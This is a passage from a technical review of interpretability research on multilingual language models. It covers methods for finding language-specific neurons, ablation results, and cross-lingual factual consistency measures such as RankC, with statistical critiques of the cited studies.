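The method then divides the languages into two clusters so that the largest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other is as small as possible. It selects the neuron if this largest overlap is at most a threshold, set at the 1st percentile over all neurons, which is 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. It labels the neuron by the smaller cluster.

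Suppose a neuron has an overlap of 0.75 between Chinese and Japanese, 0.30 between Chinese and French, and 0.35 between Japanese and French. The largest overlap between clusters is 0.35 if French is separated and 0.75 if either of the other languages is. The method therefore separates French and, because 0.35 is below the threshold, labels this a French neuron. It would give the same label whether the neuron activated strongly on French or only on the other two languages. Like LAPE, the method also depends on which languages are included. If English and Spanish were added and the neuron's activation on them resembled its activation on French, the smaller cluster would be Chinese and Japanese.

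In Llama-3.1-8B, the method selected 2,972 neurons for a single language and 654 for two or three. The main results use mean ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. The table compares the single-language neurons with LAPE's and also includes results for zero ablation. Each rise is the increase in NLL on Wikipedia text in the neurons' own language.

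| Language | LAPE neurons | Rise, zero | Rise, mean | Distribution-aware neurons | Rise, zero | Rise, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
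| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

Damage to the other languages was small, averaging 0.006 for the distribution-aware neurons. Mean ablation also lowered accuracy in the target language on a multiple-choice reading test, by 4.9 points compared with 2.8 for LAPE. The unmodified model answered 47% of the test's questions correctly. On maths problems, the loss was 9.4 points, compared with 7.0 for LAPE.

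The damage from mean ablation depends on which neurons are moved, not just on how far they are moved from their usual values. When the paper moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, the average rise was only 0.013, against 1.198 for the selected neurons.

### English neurons that are quiet on English

The distribution-aware method differs most from LAPE on English. Changing LAPE's 61 English neurons has almost no effect, whereas mean ablation of the 188 distribution-aware neurons raises the NLL by 1.47. In the 70B version of the model, the increases are 0.23 and 1.49, respectively.

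However, 70% of those 188 neurons have a negative average gate value on English text. The average over all 188 is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Most of them are therefore active on other languages and mostly inactive on English. The method labels them English neurons because English is the smaller cluster, but "non-English neurons" might be a better name.

Replacing these neurons' values on English text with their average for other languages turns them on and worsens the model's predictions. Setting them to zero, close to their usual English value, raises the NLL by only 0.011. Predicting English well therefore depends on these neurons staying inactive, but there is little evidence that it depends on what they contribute on English text. The random control does not settle whether it does, because changing a random neuron's value would not normally signal another language.

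Something similar may affect French and Spanish. The replacement value averages −0.03 over the French neurons, close to zero, yet mean ablation does four times as much damage as zero ablation. For Spanish, it does eleven times as much. A few neurons with much larger replacement values may cause most of the difference.

### Damage per neuron

The paper's main result is that, on Wikipedia text, its neurons cause 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as LAPE's. Total damage over the seven languages is only 2.1 times as large, or 3.3 times as large when divided by the total number of neurons. The 4.9 comes from dividing within each language first and then averaging, which gives small groups such as the 188 English and 199 Vietnamese neurons as much weight as the 915 Indonesian ones. This factor falls to 3.6 without English. With zero ablation, the factor is 2.4 and LAPE's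 neurons do slightly more damage in total.

Dividing by the number of neurons also wrongly assumes that their effects are additive. The two methods have 989 neurons in common. Mean ablation of these raises the NLL by 0.265 on average, and mean ablation of the remaining distribution-aware neurons raises it by 0.295. Ablating both groups together raises it by 1.198, more than twice the sum. Each group probably compensates in part for the other, so the damage per neuron depends on which other neurons are ablated.

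Comparing sets of equal size avoids the division. The paper compares such sets by selectivity, the ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in the others, taking single-language and shared neurons together. On Llama-3.1-8B, its neurons were 4 to 8 times as selective as LAPE's but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as selective as those chosen by Zhang and colleagues' score. A simpler correction may therefore provide much of the advantage over LAPE.

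### Chinese neurons shared with Japanese

Chinese is the exception in the table, because the distribution-aware method finds only 27 neurons for Chinese alone. Another 376 are in clusters with other languages, so 93% of its Chinese-associated neurons are shared. Of the shared neurons, 232 belong to Chinese and Japanese only, and mean-ablating them raises the NLL by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages have many characters in common, which probably explains much of the overlap.

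LAPE can also assign a neuron to both languages, but the paper's comparison assigns each LAPE neuron to only one, and so exaggerates how much LAPE separates Chinese and Japanese. The same cluster is also the largest in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for many languages. A neuron is "shared" here if its activations on the two languages are similar and differ from those on the other five. The method does not select neurons with the same distribution in all seven languages, although these are shared in a stronger sense.

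### Gate value or product

All of these results use the gate value. The product of the gate value and the second projection is closer to the neuron's actual effect, but LAPE works poorly on it. The product is positive about half the time in every layer, so almost every neuron has nearly equal activation rates across languages and an entropy close to the maximum.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* repeated the selection with the product but still ablated the gate value. LAPE's selectivity fell from 22.8 to 4.5 and that of Zhang and colleagues' score from 126 to 13. The distribution-aware method fell from 274 to 194, since two languages can have equal shares of positive products and still differ in how large the products are. When the product was also the quantity replaced, its selectivity was 97. (These ratios are sensitive to small changes because the damage to other languages,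 by which they divide, is close to zero.)

A neuron's gate value can also differ between languages when its contribution to the residual stream does not. If the gate value is large on Japanese text but the second projection is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Selecting neurons by the product of the gate value and the second projection avoids this error.

### Where the neurons are and how many each language has

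Studies usually describe language-specific neurons as concentrated in the first and last layers of the model. In LLaMA-2 (70B), which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues found both their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers map different languages into a common representation and the last layers turn it back into words.

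Newer models do not all fit this description. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and three other recent models. Most of the neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small peaks in the early layers. The distribution-aware paper calls its own profiles U-shaped, but its counts for Llama-3.1-8B agree better with the *Language Arithmetics* result. In those counts, 9% of the neurons selected by LAPE are in the first 16 layers and 67% are in the last eight. For the single-language distribution-aware neurons, the figures are 7% and 80%.

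The choice of languages alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since seven languages and 21 give similar profiles in the same model. LLaMA-2 and Llama 3.1 also differ in tokenizer and training text, either of which could matter, but neither paper tests the cause. Zhang and colleagues, whose main model derives from Mistral, still found a peak of language-specific neurons in the first layers. The number rose again near the end but fell in the very last layers, so they divide output production into two stages.

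The number of neurons assigned to each language should also be interpreted with caution. LAPE assigned 836 neurons to English in LLaMA-2 (70B) and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training text. The distribution-aware results suggest that LAPE's count is also low because it cannot find neurons whose low activation distinguishes English from other languages. However, the distribution-aware method also assigned fewer neurons to English alone than to French, Spanish or Indonesian alone.

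Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, more than for languages in the Latin script. They suggest that complex writing systems require more dedicated neurons. But the high count for Tibetan could partly reflect the fact that no other language in their sample uses its script. Any neuron that responds to Tibetan characters will therefore have low entropy, while a neuron that responds to a common Latin letter sequence will activate in many languages and have high entropy, even if it has the same kind of function.

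Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Many of these would presumably have counted as specific to Swedish if the sample had not included Danish and other close relatives.

### How sharing grows during training

The balance between language-specific and shared neurons changes as a model learns. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked this change in BLOOM-560M, a 24-layer multilingual model with public intermediate checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's language from the residual stream at one randomly chosen token.

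After 1,000 training steps, the classifier did well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14 and then recovered. The final layers still need to represent the language to choose the next token, but the language had become harder to identify from many of the earlier layers.

Riemenschneider and Frank also looked for neurons that respond to a concept, such as "earthquake", in each language. They again scored each neuron by average precision, this time for how well it separated sentences that contain the concept from sentences that don't. They kept the top 500 neurons for each concept and language. By late in training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons on average, whereas two random sets would share well under 1%. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17.

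They attribute this to compression. A model with limited capacity first learns separate representations of "house", "casa" and "Haus", and later merges them because one shared representation uses less capacity. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but a better model might develop shared concepts even if its capacity were not limited, and the study did not vary capacity alone.

An intervention gives some evidence of the merging itself. The researchers fixed the concept neurons found with Spanish text at their typical values and had the model generate text without a prompt. At 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mainly in Spanish. At 400,000, it wrote mostly in English, often still about the concept, so the neurons seem by then to have encoded the concept without also encoding Spanish.

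### Language identity in every layer

A layer with few language-specific neurons may still contain much information about the language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (October 2026) argue that this information is present throughout the model. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors.

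In the largest experiment, a linear classifier was used to identify about 200 languages from these averages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Another experiment used translated sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentence vectors were closest to the average for their own language. Since translations have the same meaning, the vectors were organised more by language than by meaning.

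This seems to conflict with the low accuracy that Riemenschneider and Frank found in the first layer of BLOOM. However, the studies use different models, and their classifiers receive different amounts of text. A single early token, such as a comma or "a", can occur in many languages, but the average over a sentence reflects all of its words. Averaging also strengthens weak signals. Suppose two languages differ by half a standard deviation on a single token. The best threshold then identifies the language 60% of the time from one token and 89% of the time from the average of 25 independent tokens.

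A classifier can therefore succeed where LAPE finds almost nothing. LAPE selects individual neurons that are active much more often in one language than in others. The classifier can combine small differences across all 2,048 numbers in the vector, none of which would stand out alone.

A classifier may also recover information that has no effect on the rest of the model. Suppose the residual stream in the earlier two-neuron example has a third number, 1 for English and −1 for Tamil, making the vectors (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1). A classifier can read the language perfectly from this number. But if the key vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), the activations are 3 and 1 in both languages, and the predictions are also the same if the third entry of each output vector is 0. If the first key were (1, 1, 0.5) instead, the first activation would be 3.5 in English and 2.5 in Tamil, and the language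 could affect the answer.

Such unused information is likely, since any information about the language in the token embeddings stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. The middle layers may just pass it on to the final layers, which depend on it to output words in the right language. Martins and Dunn describe the clusters as initial evidence that the model uses the information, but the clusters would form even if it didn't.

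Their experiment with ambiguous sentences comes closer to showing that the model uses the language signal. They took sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish and put a clearly Portuguese or clearly Spanish sentence before each one. The words of the ambiguous sentence stayed the same, but its vectors moved towards the language of the added sentence, so attention must have carried information over from that sentence. In the published example, though, the added sentences also differ in meaning, which could explain part of the movement. A stronger test would remove the language signal from a middle layer and measure whether the model's answers change.

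## Correlating neuron scores with factual consistency across languages

A model can carry information about a prompt's language through every layer without that information affecting its answer. To connect neurons with behaviour, researchers have to measure both on the same prompts and check whether they vary together. Ai and colleagues did this for factual recall and found a moderate correlation between neuron scores and consistency across languages. They then copied activations from one prompt to another to test whether the relationship is causal.

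### One name in another language

The prompts come from mLAMA, a dataset that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object in 53 languages. As in the Paris prompt, Ai and colleagues kept the sentence and the expected answer in English and replaced only the subject with its name in each of the other 52 languages. They also removed the subject as a baseline. Any agreement without it must come from the rest of the sentence, since "is the capital of" suggests a country whatever comes before it.

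The models were of three types. XLM-R predicts masked words, mT0 processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another, and Llama 3 continues the text. For the closer analysis, the team chose German and Indonesian as languages similar to English, and Arabic and Tamil as dissimilar ones. Indonesian is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet and has many English loanwords.

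Among the differences from English that lowered consistency, script had the largest effect in XLM-R and Llama, while every kind of difference affected mT0 less. The team also measured consistency at each layer by converting that layer's output directly into answers, skipping the later layers. In XLM-R and mT0, the consistency gap between languages similar to English and dissimilar ones started wide, narrowed at certain layers and then widened again. Consistency for dissimilar languages kept falling with depth in the 1B Llama, while in the 8B Llama it recovered from the middle layers onwards until a bottleneck in the last layer.

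*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also traces many errors to the final layers, where models move from a representation shared between languages to a language-specific one. A shortcut that bypassed those layers' computations improved accuracy and consistency. But this explanation does not fully fit the mixed prompts, because a model that answers "France" after பாரிஸ் does not have to switch to Tamil.

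### RankC in numbers

The consistency measure, RankC, comes from Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. It compares two ranked lists of answers and gives the most weight to the top ranks. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) gives the formula for a single pair of prompts with $M$ candidate answers:

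$$\mathrm{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{M-k}}$$

Here $P@j$ is the share of the top $j$ answers that the two lists have in common. The score for two languages is the average over all their prompts.

Suppose a model's top five answers to the English prompt are France, Italy, Spain, Germany and Belgium, and its top five with the Tamil name are Italy, France, Spain, India and Germany.

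| $j$ | Answers in both top-$j$ lists | $P@j$ | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.636 | 0 |
| 2 | France, Italy | 1 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 3 | France, Italy, Spain | 1 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 4 | France, Italy, Spain | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 5 | France, Italy, Spain, Germany | 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The products sum to 0.353. If the lists had the same first answer and nothing else in common, RankC would be 0.79. RankC therefore depends mainly on the top answer. It also does not account for whether that answer is right, so two lists headed by "Italy" can match perfectly even if "Italy" is wrong.

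The values are hard to compare between studies because they depend on where the candidate answers come from. Qi and colleagues had the model rank a fixed list for each fact, such as ten candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for" that include Apple, Nintendo and Germany. Two random orderings of a list of $M$ candidates share $j/M$ of their top $j$ answers on average, which gives an expected RankC of 31% with five candidates and 16% with ten. The multilingual model BLOOM-3b averaged 25% on their benchmark, BMLAMA, which has just under ten candidates per fact, so it was not far above chance. A fivefold increase in the number of parameters changed BLOOM's average by only about two percentage points. Ai and colleagues instead let the model choose answers from its entire vocabulary, so two unrelated lists can score zero.

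Newer models do better but are still far from consistent. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured consistency of 35% to 42% on BMLAMA for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The same models scored 65% to 67% on a test with four answer options, but random orderings would score 38% on that test, so having fewer options explains part of the difference.

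### The reported correlations

Ai and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between the neurons' adapted IG² scores on the English and mixed prompts, then correlated it with consistency across layers. They used Spearman's coefficient, which compares the order of two sets of values and ranges from −1 to 1.

| Model | Correlation with RankC | Correlation with agreement on the top answer |
|---|---|---|
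| mT0-base | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| mT0-large | 0.705 | 0.699 |
| XLM-R base | 0.400 | 0.397 |
| XLM-R large | 0.508 | 0.481 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.544 | 0.489 |

All ten values are marked as significant at the 5% level. The two columns are similar because RankC depends heavily on the top answer, so the second adds little independent evidence. The table does not include the 8B Llama.

Plots of the neurons' scores are consistent with this. The scores for Indonesian names are almost the same as those for English names, and the scores for Tamil names differ slightly from the English ones. Ai and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why a model is highly consistent only for certain pairs of languages.

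### Copying English activations into the mixed prompt

Ai and colleagues tested for a causal effect by copying feed-forward activations from the English run into the mixed run at every token, for Tamil and Arabic names. They patched four layers in the smaller models and five in the larger ones, choosing by hand layers where the two distributions of IG² scores looked noticeably different. In mT0-base, for example, they patched layers 0, 3, 10 and 11 for Tamil and layers 0, 1, 9 and 10 for Arabic.

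Patching improved consistency in the middle and later layers of mT0-large and in XLM-R large, but brought no substantial gain in the smaller versions of these models. In Llama, by contrast, consistency improved in the 1B model but not in the 8B model. Ai and colleagues conclude that there is a "potential causal relationship" that depends on the model's architecture and size.

An improvement would not be surprising even if the neuron scores were useless for choosing layers. The patched activations come from a run with "Paris" in the input, so they carry information about Paris and the English answer into the mixed run. Copying more activations should generally make the two runs more alike. The scores help only if the chosen layers do better than other layers, but Ai and colleagues report no comparison with random layers or random neurons. A stack of 12 layers has only 495 possible sets of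 four, so testing them all to see where the chosen set ranks would take little compute. One could also choose the layers on half of the facts and measure the effect on the other half.

The patching can also misalign tokens, because the formula copies the activation at the $i$-th token of the English prompt to the $i$-th token of the mixed prompt. If "Paris" is one token and the Tamil spelling is three, the activation from "is" goes to the second token of the Tamil name, and every later word is misaligned too. Ai and colleagues do not explain how they handle names of different lengths. Misalignment could weaken the intervention most for languages in which names split into many tokens.

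The patching may have failed in some models because the score selected the wrong neurons, not because feed-forward neurons are unimportant there. A difference between zero-baseline scores can select neurons whose activations are equal in both runs, and copying those activations has no effect.

Other attempts to push a model's internal state towards English while it runs have also had mixed results. INCLINE uses parallel text to learn a mapping from hidden states in another language to their English counterparts. The team that proposed it reported gains, but in the comparison by Qi, Wang and colleagues it lowered RankC on BMLAMA in all three models, by 0.7 to 15.7 points. This suggests that making internal states more similar does not guarantee more similar answers. Training the models directly to rank answers in the same order in every language raised RankC by 13 to 20 points when all the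 languages were trained together.

### Layers and language pairs

Ai and colleagues draw a conclusion about pairs of languages, but their correlation compares layers. Within a single pair, such as English and Tamil, layers with larger score differences might also have higher RankC, even if the size of the difference has no relation to consistency across pairs. Testing the claim would require one neuron measurement and one consistency measurement for each of the 52 languages. The plots of neuron scores cover only German, Indonesian, Arabic and Tamil. With four languages, even a perfect correlation between the two rankings, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12.

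The sign is also puzzling. If larger differences between neuron scores make answers less consistent, the correlation with RankC should be negative, but all the printed values are positive. Ai and colleagues may have reported the strength of the correlation without its sign, or measured similarity instead of difference. If the table is correct as printed, layers with larger differences are more consistent, which contradicts the explanation.

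A positive correlation could arise simply from the size of the scores. Suppose a neuron in an early layer scores 0.010 on the English prompt and 0.008 on the mixed one, and a neuron in a late layer scores 0.10 and 0.08. Both scores fall by a fifth, but the absolute difference is ten times as large in the late layer. If answers also happen to be more consistent in layers with large scores, the absolute difference will rise with RankC. Dividing each difference by the size of the scores would show whether score size explains the correlation.

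Even a negative correlation across languages would not show that particular neurons cause inconsistency, because a drop in the answer's probability changes the neuron scores and usually also makes the answers less consistent. Suppose the probability of "France" is 0.60 with the English name and 0.10 with the Tamil one, and zeroing a layer reduces both to almost nothing. If the program scales the whole layer together, the layer's neuron scores must sum to about 0.60 in one run and 0.10 in the other. The absolute differences between the two runs' scores must then add up to at least about 0.50, whichever neurons are responsible. One way around this would be to compare only prompts on which the model gives the correct answer similar probabilities.

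### How many observations

The significance of a correlation depends on the number of independent observations. XLM-R base has 12 layers, and with 12 observations a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.400 has a p-value of about 0.20. The 0.528 for mT0-base would also not be significant if it came from 12 layers.

Ai and colleagues mark both values as significant, so they probably pooled layers from several languages. If they used all four, XLM-R base would contribute 48 points, and the p-value for 0.400 would fall to about 0.005. But these points are not independent, because all four languages are compared with the same English scores and each layer works on the residual stream that the previous layer produced. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The true p-value cannot be calculated from the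 published table, but it could be anywhere between these two figures, or above the higher one if neighbouring layers are very similar.

It is safer to treat each language as one observation, by computing a separate correlation over layers for each language and then testing whether the 52 correlations are consistently above or below zero. The result would still be about layers, but it would no longer count each language 12 or 24 times.

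### Depth as a common cause

Another weakness of correlating over layers is that almost everything in a transformer changes with depth. Scores based on plain probability, such as the adapted IG², tend to favour the top layers, and the curves in Ai and colleagues' paper show that consistency changes with depth too. Two quantities that both change with depth will usually correlate, even if neither affects the other.

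Partial correlation estimates how much of a relationship remains after allowing for a third variable. Let $r_{sc}$ be the correlation between score differences and consistency, and let $r_{sd}$ and $r_{cd}$ be their correlations with depth. Then

$$r_{sc \cdot d} = \frac{r_{sc} - r_{sd}\, r_{cd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sd}^2)(1 - r_{cd}^2)}}$$

Suppose that score differences and consistency each have a correlation of 0.7 with depth. An observed correlation of 0.53, about the value for mT0-base, then becomes

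$$\frac{0.53 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.7^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.51} \approx 0.08$$

If both correlations with depth were 0.7, controlling for depth would remove nearly all of the 0.53 correlation. The correlation for mT0-large would fall from 0.705 to 0.42, and the one for XLM-R base would fall from 0.400 to −0.18. The 0.7 is hypothetical, and the true values may be smaller. If both were 0.5, for instance, 0.53 would fall only to 0.37. Ai and colleagues do not report either correlation with depth, so the size of the problem is unknown, but they have the data to calculate it.

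The partial correlation formula removes only a steady rise or fall with depth. Consistency in XLM-R and mT0 rises and falls more than once for some languages, so much of depth's effect could remain. Comparing languages within one layer avoids this problem because depth is the same for every observation. For layer 8, for example, one would correlate the average score difference for each of the 52 languages with that language's RankC in the same layer. If the correlation were negative in most layers, depth could not be the reason.

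### Script, tokenisation and training text

Comparing languages within a layer controls for depth but not for differences between the languages. Tamil differs from English in script, how the tokenizer splits names, and how much text the model learned from. Each of these differences could affect both neuron scores and the consistency of answers, even if neither the scores nor the consistency causes the other.

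When a name is spelled the same in both languages, as "Paris" is in English, German and Indonesian, replacing it leaves the prompt unchanged. RankC is then exactly 1 and every neuron's score difference is exactly 0, even though the model has not had to connect the two languages. Ai and colleagues do not describe removing such prompts. These prompts could account for some of the contrast between Indonesian, whose scores look almost identical to those for English, and Tamil, where identical spellings are impossible.

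Languages that share more tokens generally give more consistent answers. Qi and colleagues compared every pair of 53 languages and correlated RankC with the overlap between the two languages' tokens. When they measured overlap on a separate set of translated sentences, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.65 in three models. RankC's correlation with how closely related the languages are was only 0.28 to 0.40. Russian and Ukrainian, which share many tokens, were the most consistent pair in BLOOM-3b. Yet when asked where David Cameron worked, the model answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian, and the token overlap between those two questions was low. Qi and colleagues conclude that facts pass between languages mainly through shared tokens, in a rather shallow way.

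The p-values, some as small as $3 \times 10^{-195}$, treat the 1,378 pairs as independent, but each of the 53 languages appears in 52 of them. A permutation test would be more appropriate. It shuffles the language names in one of the two tables, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a value as high as the real one. Correlations this strong would probably remain significant under such a test, but weaker ones, such as the 0.15 between geographical closeness and consistency in BLOOM-3b, might not.

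In a small experiment in the same paper, Qi and colleagues used ROME to insert false facts into BLOOM-3b in English, such as "Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft". They chose facts whose subject and object have the same tokens in every language tested. The table shows the logit for "Microsoft" as a share of the combined logits for "Apple" and "Microsoft".

| Language of the question | RankC with English | Before the edit | After the edit |
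|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 52% | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Hungarian | 26% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Greek | 24% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The other five facts followed the same pattern. Since the names were identical, shared name tokens cannot explain why the edit transferred to Spanish but hardly to Greek. BLOOM's training corpus included Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek, so the model may handle questions in the last two languages poorly. The lack of training data would then explain both the low RankC and the failed transfer.

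Changing one cause at a time gives better evidence than correcting for it statistically. To test the effect of script, Ai and colleagues rewrote Bengali and Arabic names in Latin letters, but their conclusions are hard to reconcile. They state in the main text that transliteration does not improve consistency, whereas they report in the appendix that it helps two models, XLM-R base and XLM-V, and makes little difference in models trained to link translated words. The appendix result would make sense if script is an obstacle only for models that have not learned to link the two spellings.

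To test the effect of tokenisation, the team compared XLM-R with XLM-V, a similar model whose vocabulary has about 902,000 tokens instead of 250,000. Consistency was slightly higher in XLM-V. The improvement had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much shorter a language's tokenised names became, but in many languages their average length fell by less than a fifth, so there was little change to measure. Splitting the same name into more pieces within one model, or respelling an English name, would test tokenisation more directly.

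Changing the training had a larger effect. Consistency rose considerably after training on text with entity names switched into other languages, and after training with an extra objective that aligns translated words. The gains were largest for languages not written in the Latin script. Instruction tuning brought little improvement. If differences in neuron scores cause inconsistency, those differences should shrink in the models that became more consistent, and shrink most for the languages that gained most. Ai and colleagues report that the models' overall representations became more similar, but they do not report the IG² scores needed to test this prediction.

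The effect of data volume is the hardest to isolate in an existing model, because its training text is fixed. A partial correlation can include the amount of text per language, along with script and token overlap. 52 languages are enough for a few such variables, but these are strongly related to one another and to language family, so the estimates would be imprecise. The alternative is to train new models on equal amounts of text in each language.

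### Neuron alignment and benchmark scores

*From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares languages instead of layers. Its method, NeuronXA, records which feed-forward neurons are active at each token of 100 English sentences and their translations. It averages these on-off values over each sentence, giving later tokens more weight, and compares every English sentence with every translated one. The score for a layer is the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other, in both directions. Averaging over layers gives each language one score, based on activation rather than attribution.

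Across languages, this number correlates strongly with model performance. The correlation averaged 0.9556 over nine models and three benchmarks for reading, science and general knowledge. It averaged 0.8514 for two tests of how well abilities transfer from one language to another, with 0.93 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.77 for factual knowledge. The factual test uses the BMLAMA data, so it is the closest to the question that Ai and colleagues ask. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to the small size of the factual dataset.

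They also argue that neurons are a better basis for such a score than sentence embeddings, which are vectors built from the residual stream. This depends on how one averages the tokens:

| Average correlation with the three benchmarks | Later tokens weighted more | All tokens weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive neurons | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.895 | 0.939 |

With equal weights, embedding similarity between translations predicts the benchmarks as well as neuron similarity does. When the best version of each is used, neurons are ahead by less than 0.02. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about feed-forward neurons in particular.

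The correlation of 0.9556 between alignment and benchmark scores could have a common cause, such as the amount of training text in each language. A model trained on a lot of German text will probably both represent German sentences like their English translations and do well on German tests. If alignment and benchmark scores each had a correlation of 0.95 with the amount of training text, the partial correlation between them would be 0.54. If each had a correlation of 0.97, it would be 0.25. Huang and colleagues do not adjust for the amount of text. They use Pearson's coefficient, which can also be high when the languages fall into two groups, one with good scores on both measures and one with poor scores, even if the measures are unrelated within each group.

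Another of their results, a correlation over training time, has the same weakness as a correlation over layers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a million pairs of English and Icelandic sentences and measured alignment and translation quality during training. Alignment correlated with translation quality at 0.96 on one measure of quality and 0.93 on another. But training on translations should improve both over time, so a high correlation would appear even if neither influenced the other. It would be more informative to test whether an unusually large rise in alignment between two checkpoints comes with an unusually large improvement in translation.

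NeuronXA still works well for its stated purpose of estimating a model's ability in many languages from 100 translated sentences, which does not require neuron similarity to cause that ability. But the results give no reason to expect that making neurons more alike across languages would improve a model's answers.

### Attention units and feed-forward units

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, removed several of these common causes by training their own models. Each was a 12-layer GPT-2 with English as its second language and one of 15 others, including German and Japanese, as its first. The team sampled the same amount of text for every language, built each tokenizer from equal shares of the two languages, and tried to filter out sentences that mixed languages. They trained every model for 64,000 steps and introduced English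 at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. The later they introduced English, the more the first language dominated.

The task tested grammar rather than factual recall. The models had to prefer a correct English sentence to an incorrect one, and in the "primed" condition the input began with a translation of the correct sentence into the model's first language. To find grammar units, the researchers selected the 5% of units in each part of a layer whose activations rose most reliably on correct sentences, treating feed-forward neurons and attention units separately. Setting all the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by up to 3 percentage points, while zeroing the same number of random units lowered it by less than 1 point.

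For attention units, the change in damage when the model had read the translation correlated with the syntactic distance between the first language and English, meaning how much their grammars differ. This correlation was significant when English was introduced after 16,000 steps and reached −0.73 after 48,000. Issam and colleagues interpret this as attention carrying grammatical information from the earlier sentence, which helps when the two grammars are similar and interferes when they are not. For feed-forward neurons, they found no significant correlation at any stage.

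Zeroing the feed-forward neurons lowered accuracy, so they did matter, but their importance did not vary detectably with the distance between the languages. With only 15 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, and a true correlation of 0.4 would go undetected about two times in three. Showing that attention and feed-forward units differ would require testing the difference between the two correlations, a test the study does not report.

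The result is still relevant to the Paris prompt, which also relies on attention to carry information from the name to the end of the sentence. If that transfer fails, the feed-forward neurons at "of" will receive a different input, and their scores will change as a consequence of the failure. Ai and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, so their correlation cannot distinguish a fault in these neurons from a fault in attention. Patching attention outputs and feed-forward activations separately, on the same prompts, could distinguish the two. The two studies also differ in model size and task, so attention may matter less for facts than it did for grammar.

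Issam and colleagues used several controls that studies of large multilingual models usually lack. They compared the grammar neurons of models with different first languages. Models that start from the same random weights may share some selected neurons for that reason alone, so the team measured the overlap in untrained models with the same starting weights and adjusted for it with a partial correlation. In trained models given a translation first, neuron overlap still fell as the grammatical distance between the first languages grew, with a correlation of −0.37 when English came in last. Models trained only on English with the same tokenizers showed no significant relationship, so the tokenizer is an unlikely explanation. However, the 105 pairs behind the −0.37 correlation come from only 15 languages, so a permutation test would be appropriate here as well.

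To test the effect of script, the team rewrote the text of seven languages in Latin letters and retrained the models from scratch. Reading a translation first corrected more of the retrained models' errors than it had with the original script. It also introduced more new errors, but that increase was not statistically significant. Script therefore affects how much one language influences another, even with equal amounts of training text. However, the rewriting also changed the tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of script from that of tokenisation.

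## Neuron scores and differences in refusal, social bias and cultural knowledge

Researchers who score neurons for refusal, social bias or cultural knowledge first choose texts that bring out the behaviour. The choice of texts affects which neurons they select, and in some studies so does the behaviour itself.

### Safety neurons and attack success

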